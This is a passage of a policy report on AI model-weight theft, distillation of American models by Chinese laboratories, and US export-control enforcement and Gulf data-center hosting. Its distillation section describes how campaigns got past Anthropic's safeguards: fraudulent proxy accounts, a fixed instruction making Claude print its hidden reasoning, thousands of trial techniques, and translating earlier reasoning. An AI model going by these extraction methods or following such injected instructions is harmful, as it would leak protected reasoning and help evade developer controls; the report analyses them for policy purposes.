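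Much of what Ding took concerned Google's AI chips, and none of the best-known thefts from the industry has involved a leading model's weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes two other thefts. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its models. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research center on emerging technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes. The Mercor hackers therefore moved about as much data as they would have needed to steal such a model, though Mercor may have had weaker defenses than the laboratories do.

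The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has stolen such weights. The owner still has its copy after a theft, so it may not notice, and a state that stole the weights would have good reason to use them quietly.

### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Google researchers described it in 2015, and developers still use it on their own models. Google, for example, trains its cheaper Gemini Flash models on answers from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

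In such a campaign, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a Chinese laboratory goes through proxy services because Anthropic does not allow access from China. These services open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

The laboratory then sends questions in the areas where it wants its own model to improve, such as programming or long tasks that use other software. The most valuable output it can collect is the reasoning the model produces before its final answer. Anthropic tries to prevent customers from collecting this reasoning, so the laboratories look for ways around the restriction. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different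 technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. A third asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages.

The laboratory saves the questions and answers and trains its own model to give similar answers to the same questions. This requires a reasonably good starting model and chips to train it on.

A developer can also collect a model's answers to questions other people wrote. Some proxy services save and sell their customers' conversations. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, passed some of its users' requests to Claude without telling the users, and kept the exchanges for training.

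### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, and in September 2026 it accused Moonshot of doing it on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic has published most of the numbers on distillation, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and then in a letter to senators (described in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). American security agencies followed with an advisory on September 8, which eSecurity Planet summarized in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

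| Published in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba's Qwen laboratory | Nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, April to June |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| September | NSA, FBI and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |

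The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so they can't be added to get 180 million. The February figure is about 670 exchanges per account. A programmer using Claude to write code could easily send that many, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts.

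None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not answer a June request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the September advisory by calling the allegations groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

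The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. That does not answer the complaint about stolen cards and false identities.

### How much ability transfers

Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how much Chinese firms gain from distilling American models. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that they do distill them and that they gain something from it. Distillation can't copy a whole model, but it speeds up or replaces some stages of training, mainly by supplying good training data. Toner considers it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

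Anthropic makes the stronger claim that, in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over but safeguards don't. Anthropic has an interest in making distillation look serious, and its summary gives no measurements that outsiders could check, but it can run experiments on Claude that they can't.

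The dispute over Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, shows how hard it is to judge a particular case of alleged distillation. American officials had accused Moonshot of intellectual property theft. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, that researchers saw no evidence of distillation and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic has since described Moonshot's collection of Claude exchanges in some detail. This makes it more likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but it doesn't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from them.

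### The legal response to distillation

Distillation breaks Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's terms of service, but a breach-of-contract suit against someone who used a false name would achieve little. Paying for access with stolen cards is a crime, but the crime is the same whatever the thief buys.

Trade-secret law is hard to apply to distillation because developers sell their models' answers to the public, so it is difficult to argue that the answers are secret. Toner suggests that distillation might count as taking trade secrets improperly if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. A model's hidden reasoning probably qualifies as a trade secret more easily than its answers do, since developers try to keep it from customers. Whether distillation takes trade secrets also matters for sanctions, because the law used against Ding's company and MiraclePlus applies only to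 trade secrets.

Export law probably never treated using a model over the internet as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such use, but a laboratory that already hides behind thousands of false accounts would keep using them. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July 2026 that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist. This would make it harder for them to buy American chips and software, but would not obviously stop them from buying answers from American models.

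So far the government has mostly offered help. In April 2026 the White House said it would share intelligence with American companies and develop best practices against distillation, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). Toner asked Congress for similar help, including antitrust guidance, because company lawyers were advising laboratories to limit what they told each other about attacks. Toner also warned that measures aimed only at distillation could drive away ordinary customers or take staff from more important work, such as detecting Chinese use of the models for cyberattacks.

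Limiting who can use a model seems to work against distillation. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected partners, but it would lose most of its customers if it sold every model that way.

### Publication

Section 734.7 of the EAR, the exclusion for published material, lets an American company post its weights without a license for anyone to download, including a Chinese ministry. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter links the exclusion to the First Amendment through the protection of free access to information.

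BIS already keeps some published files subject to the EAR, including ready-to-print 3D files for guns and some encryption software. It could write a similar rule for weights, although the rule would have to survive the free-speech challenge that the Bernstein and Junger cases left unsettled. The rule would only matter before the weights are first posted. After that, thousands of people may have copies without having signed any agreement, and the developer cannot recall them.

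It is harder to say whether US law still covers stolen weights after a thief posts them online. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the owner never agreed to let anyone pass the weights on and so they are not "published". The argument might help in prosecuting a company that used the weights, but it wouldn't get them back.

Foreign developers can also publish weights without US permission. An essay in Lawfare pointed out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the day after Commerce sent its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Several of the companies accused of distillation publish their weights, so abilities taken from a closed American model can end up in weights that anyone can download.

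Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. The general argument seems right, because training a leading model still takes many advanced chips, and BIS controls those regardless of what a developer plans to do with the weights.

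Much of the industry opposes broader restrictions. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese open models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad limits on open models, according to Lawfare. China might restrict its own models first. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits that would include open weights, but the list its commerce ministry proposed in October exempts technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne.

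### What a control on weights still buys

The best open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese. They are some months behind the strongest closed models on sale, and further behind the models that leading laboratories have built but not released. The gap can be smaller for a particular task. In Anthropic's own tests, for example, Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the security findings that had led Commerce to restrict Claude Fable 5.

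A control on weights can therefore delay the spread of a model's abilities by months at most, which is roughly what BIS said it wanted in January 2025. A few months would be useful against some dangers. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer can use that time to help other companies fix them before attackers have the same ability.

But the control adds less to those months than it appears to, because American developers already have strong reasons not to give their best weights to Chinese competitors. Anthropic won't even sell them access to its models. A license requirement mainly affects friendly or neutral buyers, such as the Emirati company that wants its own copy, and American developers that want to store weights overseas. In those cases, it is most useful for imposing security conditions, so that a foreign copy isn't easier to steal than the original.

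Keeping rivals dependent on distillation is also worthwhile. Alibaba had to send 151 million questions over three months, replace accounts as Anthropic banned them, and then train its own model. Even then, it got only some of Claude's abilities. Someone who reached the weights file over a fast connection could copy the whole model in a few hours and run it where Anthropic could not monitor its use.

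None of this helps if a state steals the original copy in California, which even the diffusion rule left to the developer to protect.

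## How would a breach be found and punished?

If someone copied controlled weights out of a foreign data center and sent them to China, the company running the data center would have the best chance of noticing. BIS would probably find out only if that company or the developer reported it, and the diffusion rule did not clearly require either of them to. Export law has severe penalties for companies, but a thief in China has little to fear from them, and punishing anyone would not recover the weights.

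Suppose BIS had enforced the rule and an American developer had stored a copy of its best model, a one-terabyte file, on an American cloud company's servers in Abu Dhabi under License Exception AIA. A technician at the data center copies the file for a broker, and a week later the model is running on a server in Shanghai.

| Step | Who could know | Who had to tell BIS | What BIS could do |
|---|---|---|---|
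| The developer counts its training operations | The developer | Nobody | Ask for the records and penalize a false count |
| The developer copies the weights to Abu Dhabi | The developer and the cloud company | Nobody | Review the records, if it knew to ask |
| The technician copies the file | The cloud company, from its logs | The cloud company, if it was an approved chip buyer and had missed a requirement | Withdraw the approval, fine the company or restrict its exports |
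| The file goes to Shanghai | The technician, the broker and the buyer | The sender, by applying for a license | Blacklist or prosecute anyone it could identify |
| The buyer runs the model | The buyer, and perhaps an intelligence agency | Nobody | The same |

### Who would notice, and who had to report it

Each developer classified its own model, and no outsider had to check its count of training operations. A developer that undercounted could have sent its weights abroad without meeting any of the security conditions.

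The developer in this case has counted correctly. BIS may still not know that there is a copy in Abu Dhabi to steal.

A terabyte leaving the network in one night would stand out in the cloud company's logs. A technician who carried a disk out, or whose job was to read the logs, would be harder to catch.

Under paragraph 11 of Supplement No. 10, validated end users had to tell BIS if at any time they had not met one of the requirements. Companies that held weights without this status had no such duty. Even an approved company that lost weights could argue that it had met every requirement and so had nothing to report. Paragraph 16 required approved buyers of chips to report within 30 days any theft, loss or tampering during shipment, but the supplement had no equivalent for weights.

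The cloud company's contract would probably require it to tell the developer, who would decide whether to report the breach to the government. The developer might want the FBI's help, and BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty. But disclosure could frighten customers and lead to an investigation of the developer's own conduct. Other laws sometimes require disclosure. For example, a company listed on an American stock exchange has to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

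Customs would not notice a breach, because a file sent over the internet is not inspected at a border and leaves no shipping record. Once the weights are in Shanghai, the only evidence is how the buyer uses them. If the buyer sold access to the model, the developer might recognize its answers, but a model distilled from the original would give similar answers. If a military institute ran the model on a closed network, probably only an intelligence agency could find out.

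### What an inspector could check

The yearly outside assessment covered only the NIST controls in paragraph 14, so it would not have closed this gap. The rule did not require an independent check of the rate limits in paragraph 15 or the staff vetting in paragraph 18, the two paragraphs most relevant to a technician copying weights. The assessor also tested whether controls were in place, not whether someone had already taken a copy.

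The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also audit the records and facilities of validated end users itself. These audits suited chips, which an inspector can count and compare with an inventory. BIS also expected companies seeking approval for a single country to explain how they could prove that chips had not left it, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. These checks would not detect the copying of a weights file, because the original would still be in Abu Dhabi and every record about it could be accurate.

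American export officials have no police powers in Abu Dhabi, so they need the host government's agreement as well as the company's to inspect a building there. Since October 2022, BIS has had a policy of restricting companies that it can't inspect because their government prevents it, first by putting them on a list of unverified buyers and eventually on the Entity List. That threat works on a data center that needs American chips, but it is less useful if the host government itself took the weights and is willing to let the data center be punished.

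BIS's strongest tool against the cloud company was the power to revoke its approved status. Under paragraph 19, BIS could withdraw that status in one country or worldwide from a company that broke the conditions, and could refuse it chips or licenses. The threat of losing approved status would have mattered to a cloud company planning data centers in ten countries, but not to an operator without that status.

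### Red flag 28

Red flag 28 addressed a different leak, in which a cloud company's customer trains a model and then sends the weights abroad itself. The red flags BIS publishes are warning signs that should make an exporter ask questions before going ahead, such as a buyer who doesn't understand the product but wants it anyway.

The diffusion rule added a red flag for cloud companies that helped train a model above the threshold for a customer if the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for any license needed or tell the customer to get one. In the preamble, BIS discussed only American subsidiaries of foreign firms, but the red flag's text covered foreign customers generally.

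A cloud company could hardly overlook a training run of 10^26 operations, which would keep about 30,000 Nvidia H100s busy for three months at 40 percent of their rated speed. But a customer could split the work among several providers or lie about its plans, and a provider could not track the finished weights after handing them over.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A company that passes on chips could pass on model weights much more easily.

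BIS deleted red flag 28 in November 2026, in the same rule that gave data centers new duties to investigate their customers. Data centers must now check whether people in arms-embargoed countries directly or indirectly own those customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). These duties are meant to control who uses the chips, and they don't require a data center to ask where a customer will send a finished model.

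### What a company "knew"

Red flags matter because of how the EAR define knowledge. A company knows a fact if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards what it has seen or deliberately avoids finding out. If the cloud company's managers received an alert that a terabyte had left overnight and closed it unread, BIS could argue that they knew about the theft and were responsible for what they did next. Under red flag 28, BIS could have made the same argument about a provider that trained a huge model for an Emirati customer and asked no questions.

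BIS can impose civil penalties on an exporter that broke the rules by accident, so it could more easily bring a case against the developer over the export than over the theft. If investigators found that the data center had never installed rate limits, the license exception would not have applied, and the developer's original transfer to Abu Dhabi would have been an unlicensed export. BIS would not need to show that anything had reached China.

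Criminal cases require willful conduct. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, each criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Officials normally raise the dollar amount every year, but according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, they did not do so in 2026.

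The civil penalty formula works better for chips than for weights. A company that illegally sells $10 million worth of servers faces a penalty of up to $20 million, but a developer that copies its own weights to a server it rents hasn't sold anything. BIS could try to use the weights' market value, but developers seldom sell closed weights, so any figure would be open to dispute.

For a large company, losing its export privileges could be worse than the fine. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company, to stop an ongoing or imminent violation. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. Other businesses may not take part in an export transaction with the denied company, so an American cloud provider under such an order could not buy chips for its foreign data centers. After certain convictions, the Commerce Department can deny export privileges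 for up to ten years.

These penalties apply to weights only when moving them requires a license, which is much rarer now that ECCN 4E091 is gone.

### What chip smugglers left behind

BIS never enforced the control on weights, so the closest evidence comes from chip cases. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counted four federal cases between November 2025 and October 2026, involving eleven defendants and about $974 million in chips and servers. The total is rough because it adds wire payments in one case to the value of hardware in others, and some of that hardware never left the country.

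In Tampa, prosecutors said a company called Janford Realtor exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped a second shipment of 50 H200s. A Houston-area company labeled chips as "adapter modules", and workers at a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In Los Angeles, shipping paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore, which did not require a license at the time.

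The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro, an American manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025.

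According to the indictment, as described in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits. Two of the defendants, one of them a cofounder of the company, allegedly got the holds lifted and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Willy Sun, the broker accused of preparing the dummy servers, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The cofounder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large.

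The smugglers allegedly fooled auditors, but they needed warehouses, freight companies, false leases and large bank transfers. Surveillance cameras also filmed them with the stickers. The technician in Abu Dhabi needs only a disk or a fast connection. Prosecutors might find a payment from the broker, but a spy might not be paid at all.

Partial enforcement also works better for chips than for weights. A laboratory needs thousands of chips, so if agents stop half of a smuggler's shipments, the laboratory can train less. With weights, one successful copy gives the buyer the whole model. Investigators get another chance if the buyer comes back for the next model, but the buyer can use the first one in the meantime.

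Software resembles model weights more closely than servers do, and BIS has had some success in enforcing software controls. In his July 2026 testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) cited a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems over the illegal export of chip design software. That suggests BIS can punish a company for supplying something that never passes through a port. But a theft of weights wouldn't leave the contracts, invoices and support emails that a software company keeps when it supplies a customer.

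### Twenty-five officials abroad

BIS has few people to do any of this. Kessler told Congress that its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for the 2026 fiscal year, with 25 officials stationed overseas, and that they had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 overseas officials for 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as a whole received $235 million for 2026, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). It had asked for $303 million in its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), and it asked for $450 million for 2027. It had 12 officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and the number has since grown. A single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which most of the smuggled servers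 passed, according to an undated count in the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*.

BIS can still impose large penalties with few officers. It imposed $324 million in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024, and its settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment was worth $252 million. But a few large settlements with American companies are weak evidence of how many violations BIS misses abroad.

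A theft of weights might also come to light only after the five-year deadline for bringing cases has passed. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that a BIS official supports extending the deadline to ten years. For weights, the extension would help only if companies also kept their records longer than the five years the diffusion rule required.

### Would a handful of developers be enough?

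One reply is that BIS doesn't need to watch the whole world. In January 2025, it judged that developers kept the most advanced closed weights to themselves. Only a few companies train such models in the United States, and they have lawyers, compliance staff and a great deal to lose from a denial order. Unlike a chip reseller, which makes money on every server that reaches China, a developer whose weights reach China has given its product to a competitor. If those few companies obey the law, there will be few foreign copies, all in places the developers chose.

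This is a good argument about deliberate exports, where it makes weights easier to police than chips. It is weaker about theft, because a developer can obey every rule and still have its weights stolen by another company's technician. The Super Micro case is also a warning against relying on a company's compliance department when senior people there want the sale. The reply also leaves out foreign developers who train on rented American chips, the customers red flag 28 was meant to catch.

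Still, with so few companies involved, BIS could have learned much more with little effort. It could have required each developer to report where it kept every foreign copy of its model weights and to tell BIS within days of a suspected theft. A handful of officials in Washington could have read those reports, and the officers abroad would at least have known which buildings to visit.

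## How have the controls affected plans to host frontier models abroad?

The controls have affected foreign projects mainly by delaying their chips. BIS never enforced the control on weights, and American companies went ahead with data centers in the Gulf under licenses and agreements whose security terms are mostly secret. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 led politicians abroad to call for AI that Washington can't switch off. There is little evidence so far that the order changed anyone's plans for hosting American models.

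### Why developers want weights abroad

Data takes at least a tenth of a second to travel by cable from Dubai to a server in Virginia and back. Someone chatting with a model won't notice the delay, but it adds at least 50 seconds when an AI agent sends 500 requests one after another. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company's planned data center in Abu Dhabi could serve customers within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population.

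Some countries also require hospitals, banks or public agencies to keep certain records inside their borders. If the law forbids sending those records abroad for processing, a model can process them only if the developer hosts it in that country.

Cheap electricity is a reason to move AI chips abroad, and a company that trains a model abroad will have the finished weights there too. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have promoted themselves as reliable places to find the land and abundant power that AI developers want, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Even the Emirates may find the demand hard to meet. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi could, at full size, use as much as a quarter of the country's current electricity consumption.

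Other customers want control over the system they use. The Emirati AI company G42 offers governments what it calls digital embassies, in which a country's own laws govern its data and AI systems even though the machines are in another country (Gulf News' *G42 unveils Digital Embassies to let nations deploy AI with full control*). Such a contract can settle who sees the customer's data but can't change how American export law applies to the model.

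### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft's data centers in the United Arab Emirates are the best documented case. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. A month later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that a second phase of the deal could include exporting model weights, though he gave no firm date (Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024)).

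Smith said that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and that promising methods were at least a year away. In the meantime, Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate, restricted area of the data center for the chips and weights. G42 would have to check who its customers were and keep Chinese firms from using the technology to train models. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, without relying on Emirati courts.

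The Commerce Department licensed advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in September 2024. The license conditions became public only because people familiar with the deal described them to reporters (Axios, *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*, 2024). Microsoft had to keep out personnel from arms-embargoed countries, anyone on the US export blacklist, and anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. Nobody could use the facility to train models for people from the embargoed countries. The diffusion rule, issued four months later, used a test based on employment history instead. A former Chinese official who had since joined a French company might have met the license conditions, as Axios reported them, but should have failed the rule's test.

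Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the Emirates to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. Chips can run a model only if its weights are loaded onto them, so closed weights from at least one of these companies were probably in the country by then. Microsoft did not name the models or say where it stored their weights, and it may have sent some requests to data centers elsewhere.

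The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a binding security contract between two companies, Microsoft and G42. Microsoft said it covers subjects including cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks, and requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards. It did not say which standards, or how anyone would test compliance. Microsoft described the safeguards in its September 2025 chip licenses only as "updated and stringent".

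### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the first part of an Abu Dhabi campus that the U.S. and UAE presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt campus under a new technology framework between the governments, with G42 leading a group of American partners. G42 is building the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Cisco will supply the network security, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*.

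The research group Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction, with no working chips, and projected 200 megawatts for December. The December date is a rough estimate because the latest satellite image was a year old.

The site therefore probably holds no weights yet. OpenAI will have to store some there to serve customers from it, but it did not mention weights or security terms when it announced the project.

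G42 has published more, though mostly about chips. It plans to keep American chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment" with staff screening, access controls and continuous monitoring "aligned with" the NIST catalog that the diffusion rule also used. It also wants to verify each chip's location and track its use, but this would not reveal whether someone had copied a weights file. G42's public description doesn't mention the diffusion rule's FedRAMP High standard, yearly outside assessment or rate limits. Since G42's chairman is the host country's security chief, the company can't offer much protection from the host government.

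Iranian attacks have changed the plan for Stargate UAE more than export controls have. In March 2026, they damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named the Stargate campus as a potential target. Officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country, with air defenses and some underground buildings, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

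Hosting a model at several sites makes sense as a defense against missiles but makes its weights harder to protect. If OpenAI serves the same model from five sites, each site needs a complete copy of the weights, along with its own guards and vetted staff.

### Humain

Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than six gigawatts of computing capacity in the kingdom. In September 2026 it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. Humain owns the projects, but less is public about who will run the sites or whose models they will serve.

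The Commerce Department authorized 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* calculates that this was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. The security terms are secret because the Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licensing information confidential. Public documents therefore don't show whether an American developer could safely host the weights of its best models in a Humain data center.

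### What the 2025 limits would have allowed

The diffusion rule would have constrained these projects mainly by limiting where companies could place their chips. A company from one of the listed countries could get a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere. In return, it could place at most 25 percent of its computing power outside the listed countries, and at most 7 percent in any one of those outside countries. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power there. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted the whole corporate group's chips toward these limits.

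An American cloud company with chips equal to a million Nvidia H100s would have had to keep the equivalent of at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 outside the listed countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as the Emirates, so it would have had to build in at least four unlisted countries to use the whole allowance. Chips in France, a listed country, would have counted only against the 50 percent limit on chips abroad.

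These limits would have stopped American companies from building their largest clusters in the Gulf. They would have done little to prevent anyone from storing weights abroad, because 70,000 H100s have enough memory to hold more than 5,000 copies of a one-terabyte model.

For approved companies from outside the listed countries, BIS set the rising limit in each country about one generation behind the cluster it thought developers would need to train the best models. The table applies the limits to the Gulf projects. The Stargate sizes are Epoch AI's projections. The Microsoft figure is the company's own chip count converted into H100s, and the Humain estimate assumes the same number of chips per gigawatt as Stargate.

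| Project | Size in H100 equivalents | Limit that would have applied | Would it have fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips licensed by November 2025 | About 26,000 | 7 percent of Microsoft's worldwide total | Yes, if Microsoft had at least 370,000 worldwide |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts, late 2026 | 253,000 | 270,000 for G42 | Yes, narrowly |
| Stargate UAE, one gigawatt, early 2028 | About 2 million | 320,000 for G42, the 2027 figure | No, about six times too large |
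| Humain's six gigawatts | About 12 million | 320,000 for Humain, the 2027 figure | No, almost 40 times too large |

The limits on chips at the site would have depended on who owned them. If Oracle had owned the chips in the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed the equivalent of 3.6 million H100s worldwide to stay within the 7 percent limit. BIS allowed several approved companies to operate in the same country, each with its own limit, so seven Emirati owners could together have built the full gigawatt. BIS would have had to approve the operators as well as the owner. Because the operators are American, the site could have stored controlled weights.

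BIS wanted commitments from governments before approving buyers such as G42 and Humain. It could also double a country's total quota for buyers without approval, to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, if the government gave assurances about protecting the chips. An applicant could request the increase in its license application and was supposed to name the foreign officials whom Washington should contact. Even the doubled quota would have covered less than half of Stargate's first phase.

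The diffusion rule would have allowed an Emirati site large enough to serve OpenAI's models to the region, but probably not the campus that the two presidents announced. Critics can fairly count that against the rule. Its defenders would answer that it was meant to keep the largest clusters in the United States and its closest partners.

### Terms set by deal and terms set by rule

The United States has gotten concessions from the Emirates that a security rule could not easily have demanded. G42 said it would remove the Chinese company Huawei's hardware and sold its Chinese investments. The Emirati government later agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. It had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, more than twice the country's annual output, which Fortune (2025) puts at about $540 billion. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from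 the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the thinking behind this approach, which is that governments will accept conditions to get American technology, so licenses can draw them away from China.

That leverage has limits. Axios noted reports that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon took over G42's Chinese investments, so the ties may have shifted to that fund rather than ended. An Emirati investment in an American data center also doesn't make model weights stored in Abu Dhabi any safer.

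Deals have also been slow. The first large licenses under the May 2025 agreement followed months of negotiations and pressure from Nvidia, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*, and G42 waited until November for its own. The diffusion rule's license exception would have let an American developer export its weights without that wait, but not large numbers of chips.

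In July 2026 BIS put part of the Emirati arrangement into a regulation. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the Emirati government and a list of named companies receive advanced chips in the country without a license. The American companies on the list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list until April 6, 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to stay on it.

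The regulation is public, which is an improvement on a confidential license, but it names companies without setting a security standard for their data centers. A company that isn't on the list, such as Anthropic, can ask to join and should get a decision within 30 days, but it can't look up the level of protection required for approval. The regulation also doesn't mention model weights. OpenAI can now bring in chips without a license, and the public can't check how well it will protect the weights that run on them.

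Negotiated terms can be tailored to a particular site. The London arbitration clause gives Microsoft a remedy that the diffusion rule did not offer, and Microsoft said it revised the assurance agreement after hearing from members of Congress in both parties. A published minimum standard with extra terms for risky sites would have kept most of these advantages. BIS had a similar arrangement in January 2025 for companies from outside the listed countries.

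### Foreign reactions to the June 2026 shutdown

European politicians reacted within four days of the order, according to Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

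Hosting American models in Europe would not have solved the problem these politicians described. Under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would have had to cut off a French customer using a server in Paris, just as it cut off customers using servers in Virginia. A customer with its own licensed copy would have been safer, because running a file it already has is not obviously an export. But developers of the best closed models rarely sell copies, and the customer would still have needed a license for the next version.

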